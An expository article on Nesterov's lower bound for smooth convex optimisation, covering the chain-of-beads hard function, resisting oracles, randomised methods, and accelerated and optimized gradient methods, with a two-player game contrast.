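# Nesterov's lower bound for convex optimisation and what it means for training with one objective or several players

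## Convergence rates, first-order methods and kinds of convexity

Mathematical optimisation is the study of how to find the point where a function is smallest. When the function has very many variables, as the training loss of a neural network does, the usual tools are first-order methods, which use only the function's values and gradients at chosen points. The simplest is gradient descent, which repeatedly moves a short distance against the gradient. Nesterov's lower bound, named after the mathematician Yurii Nesterov, states that no first-order method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than about 1/k² after k steps on smooth convex functions of many variables. However, some training problems have several players, each with their own loss, and on certain games of this kind first-order methods converge far faster than 1/k² without the assumption normally made to obtain such speed.

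### Two small problems

The function f(x) = x⁴/4 has its minimum at 0 and gradient x³, so a step of gradient descent with step size η turns x into (1 − ηx²)x. From x = 1 with η = 0.1, the first step removes 10% of the distance to the minimum. As x shrinks, the factor 1 − ηx² approaches 1, so each step removes a smaller fraction of the remaining distance than the last. The method needs about 490 steps to come within 0.1 of the minimum and about 50,000 to come within 0.01.

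In a simple two-player game, one player chooses x to minimise the product xy and the other chooses y to maximise it. The solution is (0, 0). Extragradient, which *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (2019) traces to a 1976 paper by Korpelevich, takes a trial step, computes both players' gradients there, and uses them to update from the original point. With a step size of ½, every step multiplies the distance to the solution by about 0.90 (the calculation is in a later section). Starting at a distance of 1, the method comes within 0.1 of the solution after 23 steps and within 0.01 after 45.

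Neither problem has strong convexity, the textbook condition for convergence this fast. The function x⁴/4 is too flat near its minimum. The game looks even worse, because xy is linear in each player's own variable, so neither player has any curvature. Ibrahim, Azizian and colleagues (2019) note in *Linear Lower Bounds and Conditioning of Differentiable Games* that with a single objective and no strong convexity, only slow rates are possible in general, yet extragradient is fast on games like xy.

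In the first example, gradient descent slows down for ever with a constant step, but a different choice of step size can prevent this. Davis, Drusvyatskiy and Jiang (2024), in *Gradient descent with adaptive stepsize converges (nearly) linearly under fourth-order growth*, illustrate this with x⁴/4. Polyak's rule sets the step to the current function gap divided by the squared gradient, which here is 1/(4x²), so each step turns x into exactly ¾x. The rule requires knowing the minimum value of f, or at least a decent lower bound on it. Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2026), in *A short proof of near-linear convergence of adaptive gradient descent*, note that the constant-step method slows down in this way whenever a function grows more slowly than quadratically around its minimum.

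### Convex, smooth and strongly convex

A function is convex if it "always lies below its chords", in the words of Bubeck (2015), in *Convex Optimization*. Join any two points of the graph with a straight segment, and the graph between them never rises above it. For all points x and y and all t between 0 and 1,

f((1 − t)x + ty) ≤ (1 − t)f(x) + t f(y).

Convexity is useful because it makes local information global. The tangent plane at any point lies below the entire graph, so a point with zero gradient is a global minimum and the method cannot get stuck in a local one.

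A function is L-smooth if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved:

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖.

If a round bowl of curvature L touches the graph of an L-smooth function at any point, with the same slope there, the bowl stays on or above the graph everywhere. A gradient step is safe because the function cannot bend upwards faster than the bowl.

Strong convexity is the mirror image, with a bowl underneath. A function is μ-strongly convex, for some μ above zero, if a bowl of curvature μ that touches the graph at any point stays on or below it:

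f(y) ≥ f(x) + ∇f(x)ᵀ(y − x) + (μ/2)‖y − x‖².

For functions with second derivatives, the two conditions together keep the curvature between μ and L in every direction at every point (Chewi, 2026, *Lectures on Optimization*). The ratio κ = L/μ is the condition number. When κ = 1, the function is a round bowl; when κ is large, it is a long, narrow valley, steep across and nearly flat along the floor.

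The second derivative of x⁴/4 is 3x². It is never negative, so the function is convex, but it vanishes at 0, so no positive μ will do. (It also grows without limit, so strictly speaking x⁴/4 is not L-smooth on the whole line. On the interval from −1 to 1, where the iterates above stay, L = 3 works.)

A function can also lack strong convexity because it is flat along an entire direction. The graph of f(x₁, x₂) = ½x₁², for example, is a trough that runs along the x₂ axis. The function is convex because the right side of the chord inequality exceeds the left by ½t(1 − t)(x₁ − y₁)², which is never negative. It is not strongly convex, because its value is 0 at both (0, 0) and (0, 1) and its gradient at (0, 0) is also 0, so the strong convexity inequality would require 0 ≥ μ/2, which is false for every positive μ.

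### Linear and sublinear convergence

Linear convergence means that the error shrinks by at least a fixed factor per step, so that after k steps it is at most Aρᵏ for some constant A and some ρ below 1. The name is confusing, since the decay is exponential; it makes more sense on a logarithmic scale, where the error falls along a straight line. Sublinear convergence is anything slower than every such geometric sequence. Wright (2025), in *Optimization in Theory and Practice*, lists 1/√k, 1/k and 1/k² as typical cases, and turns each rate into a number of steps by solving for k. With A = 1 the results are:

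| Error after k steps | Steps to reach 10⁻² | Steps to reach 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 1/k | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 1/k² | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.9ᵏ | 44 | 132 |

Gaining four more digits of accuracy takes 10,000 times as many steps at the rate 1/k and 100 times as many at the rate 1/k². At the linear rate it takes 88 extra steps, and the next four digits require about the same number again.

In the first column of results, the sublinear rate 1/k² reaches an error of 10⁻² well before the linear rate 0.9ᵏ. The linear rate stays smaller only from step 85 onward. With a factor of 0.999 instead of 0.9, it would take 13,809 steps to reach 10⁻⁶, many more than 1/k² needs. A linear rate is eventually faster than a sublinear one, but for a fixed number of steps the size of ρ can matter more than whether the rate is linear.

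### What a method pays for

To prove that no method can beat a given rate, we must first define what a method is and how to measure the work it does. Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin developed the standard definitions in the 1970s, and *Acceleration Methods* (2021) still cites their 1983 book as the classical reference on lower bounds. In their model, the method has access to the function f only through a black box called the oracle. The method submits a point x, receives the value f(x) and the gradient ∇f(x), then chooses another point and repeats the process.

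The lower bound counts only queries, not the computation between them. Nemirovski (1994), in *Information-Based Complexity of Convex Programming*, defines a method as a collection of rules for where to query next, when to stop and what to output. Each rule may be any function of the replies so far, even one that no computer could evaluate. A lower bound that holds for all such methods also holds for practical ones, which have limited computing power. The query count is also a reasonable guide to running time, because computing the gradient is usually the slowest part of a step. However, the number of queries can differ from the number of steps. Extragradient makes two gradient queries per step, so its 45 steps on the game xy take 90 queries.

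In this model, however, a method can learn about f only by querying it, so the lower bounds do not apply to methods that can also read its formula. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of interior-point methods, which exploit the written structure of a problem. They generally outperform the "unimprovable" black-box methods on problems where both apply, without contradicting the lower bounds.

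A lower bound also has to concern a class of problems. For any single function with minimiser x*, there is an algorithm that ignores the oracle and outputs x*, and it is perfect on that function. Chewi calls this algorithm silly, and it is, but nothing in the definition of a method excludes it. Even an honest method can look perfect on one example: gradient descent with step size 1 minimises the trough ½x₁² in a single step. The general form, as TTIC's *Oracle Complexity Lower Bounds* (2026), a set of course notes, gives it, is

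inf over methods, sup over functions in the class, of f(x_out) − f* ≥ Δ(T),

where f* is the minimum value and x_out is the output after T queries. In words: for every method there is some function in the class on which its error is at least Δ(T). The bad function may depend on the method and on T. Most other functions in the class may be easy, and the bound is silent about them. The class must also limit how far the starting point is from a solution, since otherwise one could move the solution arbitrarily far away and make every method look hopeless.

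Nemirovski's first example, the convex functions of one variable on a given segment with values between 0 and V, shows how much the function class matters. Bisection queries the midpoint, checks the sign of the slope there and discards half the segment. It guarantees a function value within ε of the minimum after log₂(V/ε) queries, rounded up. This is a linear rate, even though the class requires neither strong convexity nor smoothness. The result is consistent with Nesterov's bound, which concerns functions of many variables, where the search region can't be halved with so little computation.

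By the early 1980s, researchers knew that no first-order method could guarantee a rate better than order 1/k² for smooth convex functions in high dimension, while gradient descent guaranteed only 1/k. Nesterov closed the gap in 1983 with a method that attains 1/k². He also devised the explicit hard function that textbooks now use to prove the lower bound, discussed in the next section. The International Mathematical Union awarded him the Gauss Prize in July 2026 for his work on optimisation.

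### Players and equilibria

With several players there is no single function to minimise. *A Tight and Unified Analysis of Gradient-Based Methods* (Azizian, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2019) defines a differentiable game as one in which player i controls a block of parameters wᵢ and has its own loss lᵢ(w₁, …, wₙ), which depends on every player's parameters. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of all the blocks at which no player can lower its own loss by changing only its own block. The game vector field v(w) lists the gradient of each player's loss with respect to that player's own parameters, and it takes the place of the gradient in minimisation. It is zero at every Nash equilibrium, and with one player it is ∇f. One step of extragradient takes w to w − ηv(w − ηv(w)). In the game xy, the two losses are xy and −xy, and the field is (y, −x), which is zero only at the origin. In general, a zero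 of v need not be a Nash equilibrium, but it always is in convex-concave problems such as this one, where the objective is convex in the minimising player's variables and concave in the maximising player's.

### Measures of error

So far "error" has had no fixed meaning. Three measures are common in minimisation: the function gap f(x_k) − f*, the distance from x_k to the nearest solution, and the gradient norm ‖∇f(x_k)‖. A method can generally check only the gradient norm as it runs, because the other two require knowing f* or the solutions.

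The function gap cannot measure convergence in a game. For example, the product xy equals its equilibrium value of 0 at (0, 5), far from the equilibrium at (0, 0). Distance to the equilibrium and the norm of v are still useful measures. Min-max problems also have the duality gap, which is the largest value the maximising player could reach against the current x minus the smallest value the minimising player could reach against the current y. If x and y are unconstrained in the game xy, this gap is infinite everywhere except at the solution. If both must stay between −1 and 1, the gap is |x| + |y|.

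Rates in different measures are not directly comparable. On functions that are both L-smooth and μ-strongly convex the danger is small, because the function gap then lies between μ/2 and L/2 times the squared distance, and a linear rate in one is a linear rate in the other. Without strong convexity the measures can come apart badly. Nemirovski warns that the search points of bisection always close in on the minimiser at a geometric rate, and yet the function value at the last of them can still be about V/2 too high. (The remedy is to output the best point found, not the last.)

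Gradient descent on x⁴/4 has the opposite problem. After 10,000 steps with η = 0.1, the distance to the minimum is still 0.022, while the gradient is about 10⁻⁵ and the function gap about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Over k steps, the distance shrinks like 1/√k, the gradient norm like 1/k^1.5 and the function gap like 1/k². The 1/k² rate is specific to this function and doesn't show that plain gradient descent attains the best possible rate. Over all convex L-smooth functions with a solution within distance R of the start, the standard guarantee for gradient descent with step size 1/L is a function gap of at most LR²/(2k).

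## Nesterov's lower bound for smooth convex functions

Nesterov's theorem covers methods that build their iterates out of gradients. Under the span assumption, each iterate equals the starting point plus a linear combination of the gradients seen so far:

x_k = x₀ + c₀∇f(x₀) + c₁∇f(x₁) + … + c_{k−1}∇f(x_{k−1}).

Gradient descent has this form, and so does accelerated gradient descent, the method with a 1/k² convergence rate that Nesterov found in 1983. The assumption puts no limit on the coefficients, which may depend on information that no oracle supplies. The theorem therefore also applies to gradient descent with Polyak's step size, which requires the minimum value of f.

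### The theorem

Most courses follow the approach in Nesterov's *Introductory Lectures on Convex Optimization* (2004). The constants below are from Fawzi's lecture notes *Lower complexity bounds for smooth minimization* (2019).

Fix a smoothness constant L, a starting point x₀ and a number of steps k, and let the number of variables n be at least 2k + 1 (in other words, k is at most (n − 1)/2). Then there is a convex, L-smooth function f of n variables, with a minimiser x*, on which every method that obeys the span assumption satisfies both a gap bound and a distance bound:

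f(x_k) − f* ≥ 3L‖x₀ − x*‖² / (32(k + 1)²)

‖x_k − x*‖² ≥ ‖x₀ − x*‖² / 8.

The function depends on L, x₀ and k but not on the method, so the same function is hard for every span method.

In *Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization*, Nesterov (2012) concludes from the gap bound that no black-box gradient method can have a better rate than order 1/k² on smooth convex functions. He then applies this result to linear equations Bx = d, which can be solved by minimising ½‖Bx − d‖². When a solution exists, the function gap is half the squared residual, so a method that can only multiply by B and its transpose cannot guarantee a residual that shrinks faster than order 1/k. This also matters for games, because finding the equilibrium of a bilinear game means solving linear equations.

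The distance bound is harsher because it does not shrink as k grows. For any k, there is a function on which √(1/8), or about 35%, of the original distance to the solution remains after k steps. In Nesterov's words, "We cannot guarantee any rate of convergence in the argument", where the argument is the point x. Gradient descent with a suitable step size does approach a solution on every smooth convex function that has one, but no rate of approach holds for the whole class. The extragradient example on the game xy measured distance, so its geometric rate should be compared with no guaranteed rate for smooth convex minimisation, which is a wider gap than the comparison with 1/k² suggests.

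### The hard function and the proof

Take x₀ = 0 and n = 2k + 1, and write x[i] for the i-th coordinate of x, to keep it apart from the i-th iterate. The hard function is

f(x) = (L/8) ( x[1]² + (x[1] − x[2])² + … + (x[n−1] − x[n])² + x[n]² − 2x[1] ).

In matrix form this is (L/8)(xᵀAx − 2x[1]), where A has 2 on its diagonal, −1 directly above and below the diagonal, and 0 elsewhere. With five variables, the middle row of A is (0, −1, 2, −1, 0).

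A mechanical picture makes the function easier to follow. Since x[1]² − 2x[1] equals (1 − x[1])² − 1, the bracket is a sum of squared differences minus 1:

(1 − x[1])² + (x[1] − x[2])² + … + (x[n−1] − x[n])² + x[n]² − 1.

The function can be pictured as n beads in a row between two pegs, the left at height 1 and the right at height 0. The coordinate x[i] is the height of bead i. A spring joins each bead to its neighbours and each end bead to its peg, and every spring contributes the square of the height difference across it to the function. At the starting point every bead is at height 0, so the first spring spans the full height difference between the pegs.

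The function is convex because it is a sum of squares plus a constant. It is also L-smooth. Since (a − b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b², bounding each squared difference in xᵀAx gives xᵀAx ≤ 4‖x‖². The matrix of second derivatives is (L/4)A, so the curvature is at most L in every direction.

Now consider what one gradient can reveal. Its i-th component is L/4 times

2x[i] − (height of the left neighbour) − (height of the right neighbour),

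so it depends on bead i and its two neighbours and on nothing else in the chain. If all three are at height 0, the component is zero. At the start the only bead with a raised neighbour is the first, which sits beside the left peg, so ∇f(0) = −(L/4)(1, 0, …, 0). The iterate x₁ is a multiple of this gradient and can move only the first bead. The gradient at x₁ can then be non-zero in its second component too, so x₂ can move the first two beads, and so on. In general, if the iterates so far have moved only the first j beads, then their gradients vanish beyond component j + 1, and the next iterate moves at most j + 1 beads. (Chen (2025), in *Acceleration via Regularization and Restarting; Lower Bounds*, writes the induction out in full.) After k steps, coordinates k + 1 to n of x_k are still zero. The same is true of the average of the iterates and of the best one, so a cleverer choice of output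 does not help.

The remaining task is to find how low f can go when only the first k beads may move. Bead k + 1 is at height 0, so the total drop of 1 takes place over the first k + 1 springs. Numbers that add up to 1 have the smallest sum of squares when they are all equal, and k + 1 equal drops give a sum of 1/(k + 1). The best heights therefore lie on a straight ramp,

x[i] = 1 − i/(k + 1) for i up to k,

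and the smallest value of f on such points is −(L/8)(1 − 1/(k + 1)). With all n beads free, the same argument gives x*[i] = 1 − i/(n + 1) and f* = −(L/8)(1 − 1/(n + 1)). Subtracting one from the other and setting n = 2k + 1,

f(x_k) − f* ≥ (L/8)(1/(k + 1) − 1/(2k + 2)) = L/(16(k + 1)).

This falls like 1/k rather than 1/k², because the distance to the solution has not yet entered. Longer chains have more distant solutions. The sum of the squares of the heights on the ramp is

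‖x*‖² = n(2n + 1)/(6(n + 1)) ≤ (n + 1)/3 = 2(k + 1)/3.

Dividing the gap by this gives at least 3L/(32(k + 1)²), which is the gap bound. In his lecture, Nesterov does not round and gets the slightly sharper 3L/(4(2k + 1)(4k + 3)).

The distance bound comes from the beads that have not moved. Beads k + 1 to 2k + 1 are all at 0 in x_k, but in the solution they form the lower half of the ramp, with heights from ½ down almost to 0. The lower half is a copy of the whole ramp at half the height and half the length, so it contributes about (½)² × ½ = 1/8 of the sum of squared heights. The exact fraction is a little above 1/8 for every k.

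Three adjustments extend this to the full theorem. Shifting the function handles a starting point other than zero. Making the function constant in the extra variables handles more than 2k + 1 variables. Replacing f(x) by s²f(x/s), with s = R/‖x*‖, puts the solution at a prescribed distance R. This rescaling leaves L unchanged and multiplies both the gap and the squared distance by s².

Nemirovski comments in his lectures that "Surprisingly, the 'most difficult' smooth convex minimization problems are the quadratic ones". This is surprising because Newton's method, which also uses second derivatives, minimises a quadratic in one step. The chain is difficult only for methods that get just one gradient at each step.

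### The chain with 99 beads

For L = 1, k = 49 and n = 99, the solution has heights 0.99, 0.98, …, 0.01. It lies at a distance of √32.835, or about 5.73, from the start, and f* = −0.12375. With only the first 49 beads free to move, f cannot go below −0.1225. After 49 steps the gap is therefore at least 0.00125. (The theorem, with its rounded constant, gives 0.00123.)

The figure 0.00125 is also the smallest gap that a span method can reach in 49 steps, because one method attains it. The conjugate gradient method moves, at every step, to the lowest point in the whole span of the gradients seen so far. On a quadratic it can do this with one gradient query per step. On the chain its k-th iterate is the straight ramp over the first k beads, which gives the following values:

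| Steps | Smallest possible gap | Distance from that point to the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12375 | 5.73 |
| 9 | 0.01125 | 5.20 |
| 24 | 0.00375 | 4.33 |
| 49 | 0.00125 | 2.89 |
| 98 | 0.0000126 | 0.06 |
| 99 | 0 | 0 |

After 49 steps, the best possible method has removed 99% of the gap in function value but only half of the distance to the minimiser. Gradient descent with step size 1/L still has a gap of 0.0129 after the same number of steps, about ten times that of the best possible method.

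### More variables than steps

The table also shows where the theorem stops applying. The smallest gap falls smoothly at first, then drops sharply, and the 99th step solves the problem exactly. Chewi proves that conjugate gradient always finds the exact minimiser of a quadratic function of n variables in at most n steps. Each new gradient is perpendicular to all the earlier ones, and n-dimensional space has only n mutually perpendicular directions, so after n nonzero gradients the next one must be zero.

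Some condition like n ≥ 2k + 1 is therefore necessary, even for functions that are not quadratic. According to Nemirovski, guaranteeing a gap of ε on n variables, with a solution within R of the start, takes at least a constant times min(n, √(LR²/ε)) queries. When n is much smaller than √(LR²/ε), he gives the true number as order n ln(LR²/ε), which is a linear rate without strong convexity. Bisection, from the previous section, is the one-variable case.

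The linear rate depends on n, the number of variables. Guzmán and Nemirovski, in *On Lower Complexity Bounds for Large-Scale Smooth Convex Optimization*, describe the error after k queries as falling like exp(−ck/n), for a constant c, once k is far larger than n. If LR²/ε is a million, and we ignore constants, a method with the dimension-free rate 1/k² needs about 1,000 queries. A method with the linear rate needs about n ln(LR²/ε) queries, which is about 138 for 10 variables and 14 million for a million variables. The linear rate is therefore better for 10 variables but useless for a million. The section on training with one objective discusses whether the training of a neural network has more variables than steps and meets the other premises.

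### Methods that leave the span

The proof requires only that a coordinate stay at zero until some gradient has been non-zero there, which is a weaker condition than the span assumption. Hinder and Jiang (2026), in *Asymptotic Lower Bounds for Continuous Optimization*, call methods that meet this condition zero-respecting and note that they include the vast majority of existing algorithms. Adam, a popular optimiser for neural networks, leaves the span because it rescales each coordinate separately. But it doesn't update a coordinate whose gradients have all been zero, so on the chain it also moves at most one new bead per step.

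Not all methods leave zero-valued coordinates unchanged. To prove a bound for every method, including one that always outputs the solution of the 99-bead chain, the choice of function has to depend on the method. Drori (2016), in *The exact information-based complexity of smooth convex minimization*, lists resisting oracles among the standard ways to prove lower bounds, along with worst-case functions like the chain and reductions to statistical problems.

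A resisting oracle answers each query with the least helpful answer that keeps some function in the class consistent with all the answers so far. The proof chooses such a function only after the method stops. If the method is deterministic, it would have made the same queries and received the same answers had that function been fixed from the start.

Nesterov's lecture has a simple example outside convex optimisation. The class consists of functions, not necessarily convex, on an n-dimensional box with sides of length 1. Between any two points, a function's value changes by at most L times the largest change in any coordinate. Suppose the box is divided into pⁿ equal small boxes and the oracle answers every query with the value 0. If the method makes fewer than pⁿ queries, some small box contains none of them. The function may dip to −L/(2p) in that box and be 0 everywhere else, and the method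 cannot detect the dip from the oracle's answers.

Convex functions leave the oracle less freedom, since one gradient constrains the function everywhere. Guzmán and Nemirovski give a construction for minimisation over a ball of radius 1, with k queries and at least k variables. The function is a maximum of k linear pieces, each involving a single coordinate. At each query, the oracle picks the unused coordinate that is largest in absolute value at the query point. It adds a piece that increases in the direction the method has already moved along that coordinate. It lowers each new piece slightly more than the last, so that later pieces cannot change earlier answers.

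At the final query point, the newest piece is greater than −1/(2√k), however the method chose its queries. Moving a distance of 1/√k against each of the k pieces, for a total distance of exactly 1, reaches a point in the ball where they are all −1/√k or lower. The method's error is therefore at least 1/(2√k). A maximum of linear pieces has corners, so Guzmán and Nemirovski round them off in a way that depends only on the function nearby, which keeps the oracle's answers consistent. The rounded corners must be small, so scaling the function to make it L-smooth multiplies the error by a factor of order L/k^1.5, which gives a lower bound of order L/k².

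Nemirovski's lectures use quadratics to prove a lower bound of the same order for any deterministic method. The oracle starts with a quadratic like the chain and rotates it as the method runs. Each rotation preserves the answers already given and turns the rest of the quadratic so that the next query falls in the subspace to which a span method would have been confined. With these rotations, M queries may open up 2M + 1 dimensions, compared with about M for a span method. The proof therefore allows a deterministic method to save at most about half of its queries by leaving the span. For L = 1, a squared distance of 32.835 and a target gap of 0.00125, Nemirovski's formula gives a lower bound of 29 queries for any deterministic method on 99 variables, while the chain gives 49 steps for a span method. The span assumption mostly makes the proof shorter and the constant better.

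### Randomised methods

A resisting oracle works only if the method's next query is predictable. As *The Complexity of Convex Optimization with Mismatched Geometry* (2026) points out, it gives no bound for randomised methods, because it adapts the function to the queries. For a randomised method, the function has to be fixed before the method makes its random choices.

Woodworth and Srebro (2017), in *Lower Bound for Randomized First Order Convex Optimization*, explain that in the standard constructions a random guess can reveal information about every useful direction at once. On the chain, for example, a query that lifts all 99 beads by random amounts returns a gradient that depends on every spring, so the argument that each step reaches only one new bead no longer applies.

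The remedy is to hide the useful directions in a space with very many dimensions. The construction uses convex functions of bounded slope, which need not be smooth. Each function is again a maximum of linear pieces, each lower than the last by a fixed offset, but the directions of the pieces are now random and perpendicular to one another. An undiscovered piece can affect the answer only if the query has a component along its direction of at least half the offset. In high dimension, a query chosen without knowing a direction is nearly perpendicular to it, so this almost never happens, and each query reveals at most one new piece.

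A randomised method with a fixed random seed is deterministic, and any deterministic method does badly on average over the random functions. Averaging over the seeds as well shows that the randomised method does badly in expectation on at least one fixed function. *Mismatched Geometry* uses the same step for smooth functions when distance is the sum of the absolute changes in the coordinates. Its lower bound after N queries is of order 1/N³, with a proven constant of only 2⁻⁵⁰.

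In Woodworth and Srebro's theorem the cost appears in the dimension. With slope and radius both 1 and a target error of 0.1, a bound for deterministic methods needs a number of variables of order 100. Their theorem for randomised methods asks for nearly two billion. They expect that a more careful analysis could reduce this. They also state that the technique carries over to smooth convex functions, with the same rate as for deterministic methods and a polynomial increase in dimension. (Nemirovski and Yudin had already treated randomised methods, by a longer argument that textbooks rarely reproduce.)

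Randomness thus does not improve on the order 1/k² when each query returns the exact value and gradient of the whole function. Woodworth and Srebro warn against assuming the same in other settings. When the objective is a sum of many terms, as a training loss is, randomisation provably reduces the number of oracle queries.

### A different function for each number of steps

The hard function in the theorem depends on k, the number of steps. The 99-bead chain is hard for 49 steps, but conjugate gradient solves it in 99, and even gradient descent eventually converges linearly on it because of its curvature, as the section on strong convexity explains. No finite chain stays hard forever, so to show that a method is slow at step 1,000, the proof needs a chain of 2,001 beads.

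Accelerated gradient descent shows that the order of "for every k" and "there is a function" matters. Hinder and Jiang cite a result of Attouch and Peypouquet that on any single smooth convex function, k² times the gap of this method tends to zero, so the gap eventually shrinks faster than 1/k². This is compatible with Nesterov's theorem because the faster rate can take arbitrarily many steps to appear, depending on the function.

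One might hope that on any single function the improvement eventually becomes substantial, say from 1/k² to 1/k^2.1. Hinder and Jiang prove that it need not. They join infinitely many hard functions into one, with a separate block of variables for each. Block i contains a function f_i that is hard for a budget of n_i steps, and the combined function is

F(x) = Σ 4⁻ⁱ f_i(2^{i/2} xⁱ),

where xⁱ stands for the variables in block i. The factors keep F in the class. Block i has curvature at most 2⁻ⁱ and adds at most 2⁻ⁱ to the squared distance of the solution, so the total squared distance is at most 1.

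A zero-respecting method on F works on all the blocks at once, but within each block it still discovers at most one new coordinate per query. After n_i queries, block i alone contributes a gap of at least 4⁻ⁱC/n_i², for a constant C that does not depend on i. The factor 4⁻ⁱ is small but fixed, and Hinder and Jiang are free to choose the budget n_i as large as they like. If they choose it so that 1/(1 + ln n_i) is smaller than 4⁻ⁱC, the gap after n_i steps is at least

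1/((1 + ln n_i) n_i²).

This holds for infinitely many budgets, and any other factor that decreases to zero, however slowly, can replace the logarithmic one. They also prove a version for randomised methods, in which F is random and the slow behaviour occurs with probability as close to 1 as desired.

The function F must have infinitely many variables. In finite dimensions, methods for low-dimensional problems converge linearly on the whole class, so no function can keep every method's error near 1/k² as k grows.

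## How close known methods come to the bound

A lower bound is tight if some method's guarantee on the same class of functions matches it, either exactly or only in order, with the same power of k but a different constant. On smooth convex functions of many variables, accelerated gradient descent matches the order 1/k² of Nesterov's lower bound, and a variant called the optimized gradient method exactly attains a sharper lower bound by Drori. Both methods use momentum. Without momentum, and with step sizes chosen in advance, gradient descent can guarantee at best an error of order 1/k^1.27. Researchers completed the proof of this limit in November 2026.

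### Gradient descent with a constant step

The Huber function, a quadratic bowl with straight walls, shows what holds gradient descent back. In one dimension with L = 1, it equals x²/2 within a distance δ of the minimum and continues beyond that in a straight line of slope δ. Suppose gradient descent starts at distance 1 and takes k steps whose sizes add up to H. On the wall every gradient has size δ, so the method moves a distance Hδ, and the remaining function gap is δ(1 − Hδ) − δ²/2. This is largest when δ = 1/(1 + 2H), in which case the method never reaches the bowl and the gap is δ/2. For general L and a starting distance R, with step sizes measured in multiples of 1/L, the result is

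f(x_k) − f* ≥ LR² / (2(1 + 2H)).

With the step size 1/L, H equals k and the gap is LR²/(4k + 2). Longer steps increase H, but on the quadratic Lx²/2 a step of size h/L multiplies the distance to the minimum by |1 − h|, so any constant step above 2/L diverges. According to Ye and Liu (2026), in *Silver Rate Is (Almost) Optimal for Gradient Descent*, the larger of the gaps on these two functions is the exact worst case over the whole class for every constant step below 2/L. So no constant step can beat order 1/k. The best one, just under 2/L, only about halves the worst-case gap of the step 1/L.

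### What momentum adds

Accelerated gradient descent keeps two sequences of points, x and y, and a number θ. It starts with y₀ = x₀ and θ₀ = 1, and repeats three lines:

1. y_{i+1} = x_i − (1/L)∇f(x_i)
2. θ_{i+1} = (1 + √(1 + 4θ_i²))/2
3. x_{i+1} = y_{i+1} + ((θ_i − 1)/θ_{i+1})(y_{i+1} − y_i)

Line 1 is an ordinary gradient step. Line 2 increases θ by slightly more than ½. Line 3 is the momentum: it carries the point further in the direction of the latest move, y_{i+1} − y_i. The momentum coefficient is 0 the first time, 0.28 the second time and 0.78 at i = 10, and it approaches 1. After k gradient queries the guarantee is

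f(y_k) − f* ≤ LR²/(2θ_{k−1}²) ≤ 2LR²/(k + 1)².

On the wall of the Huber function, plain gradient descent moves the same distance at every step. With momentum, each step is longer than the last by roughly a quarter of a plain step, so k steps cover about the same distance as k²/8 plain steps, or about 125,000 plain steps when k is 1,000. Setting H = k²/8 in the Huber bound gives an error of about 2LR²/k². This is almost exactly the method's guarantee, so a better analysis could lower that guarantee only slightly.

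### The exact constant

For L = R = 1, the chain of beads gives a lower bound of 0.000038 on the error after 49 steps. Accelerated gradient descent guarantees an error of at most 0.00075, about 20 times as much. Both bounds can be tightened.

The improvement began with a way to compute worst cases. Drori and Teboulle observed in 2014 that a method's error depends only on the values and gradients at the points it visits. Grimmer, Jo and Park (2026), in *On Minimax Optimality and Uniqueness of Fixed-Step First-Order Methods*, state the condition that makes this useful. A list of points x_i, values f_i and gradients g_i comes from some convex L-smooth function exactly when every pair satisfies

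f_i ≥ f_j + g_jᵀ(x_i − x_j) + (1/(2L))‖g_i − g_j‖².

A computer can therefore search over finite lists instead of functions. If there are at least k + 2 variables, the search is a semidefinite programme, a type of convex problem for which reliable solvers exist.

From numerical solutions of this problem, Kim and Fessler derived an explicit form of the optimized gradient method. It replaces line 3 above with

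x_{i+1} = y_{i+1} + ((θ_i − 1)/θ_{i+1})(y_{i+1} − y_i) + (θ_i/θ_{i+1})(y_{i+1} − x_i).

The extra term is a further push along the newest gradient. On the last step, the 4 in line 2 becomes an 8, so the user must fix the number of steps in advance. The output is x_k instead of y_k. The error is guaranteed to be at most LR²/(2θ_k²), or about LR²/k², which is half the limit for accelerated gradient descent.

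With one step, θ₁ = 2 and the method is gradient descent with step size 1.5/L. The gap is then LR²/8 on both the Huber function and the quadratic Lx²/2. A shorter step would increase the gap on the Huber function, and a longer one would increase it on the quadratic.

Drori proved that no deterministic first-order method can guarantee an error below LR²/(2θ_k²) when there are more variables than steps. His proof, as Ye and Liu describe it, combines the condition on pairs with the property of Nesterov's chain that each query reveals only one new coordinate. Drori's lower bound is about ten times Nesterov's. For 49 steps with L = R = 1, the best possible guarantee is 0.000365, and the optimized gradient method attains it.

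It also has no rival of its own kind. Grimmer and colleagues consider fixed-step methods, which have the form

x_i = x₀ − (1/L)(W_{i,0} g₀ + … + W_{i,i−1} g_{i−1}),

with every coefficient W_{i,j} written down before the run. They prove that, with at least k + 2 variables, the optimized gradient method is the only one of these methods with the best guarantee. Their proof searches for the method and the certificate of its error at the same time. It reduces this search to choosing k + 1 non-negative weights that add up to 1, so as to make the largest of k + 1 terms as small as possible. The only solution makes all the terms equal, and that equality determines every coefficient.

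Uniqueness does not extend to methods that adapt to the gradients they receive. The Subgame Perfect Gradient Method, for example, has the same worst-case guarantee but improves on it when the oracle's answers are informative. The optimal method also depends on how error is measured. Grimmer and colleagues prove that, when error is measured by the final gradient norm, OGM-G is uniquely optimal for a given initial function gap and Lemniscate is uniquely optimal for a given initial distance.

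### Step sizes instead of momentum

In principle, better step sizes might replace momentum, and for quadratic functions they do. In 1953 David Young used Chebyshev polynomials to derive step sizes that let gradient descent attain the order 1/k² on convex quadratics. Nesterov's chain is quadratic, so it cannot show that gradient descent needs momentum. However, Altschuler and Parrilo (2026), in *Stepsize Hedging*, warn that Young's steps can make gradient descent diverge on other convex functions. For decades the best guarantee for gradient descent without momentum on the general class remained 1/k.

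Altschuler found the first improvement in his 2018 master's thesis, for strongly convex functions. If the curvature lies between 1 and 4, the best constant step is 2/5, which leaves at most 0.6 of the distance to the minimum after one step and 0.36 after two. Alternating steps of 1/3 and 1/2 leaves at most 1/3 after two. On a quadratic of curvature 1, the short step leaves 2/3 of the distance and the long step halves what remains. On a quadratic of curvature 4, the short step leaves 1/3 and the long step overshoots to an equal distance on the other side. Altschuler proved that no function in the class is worse than these two.

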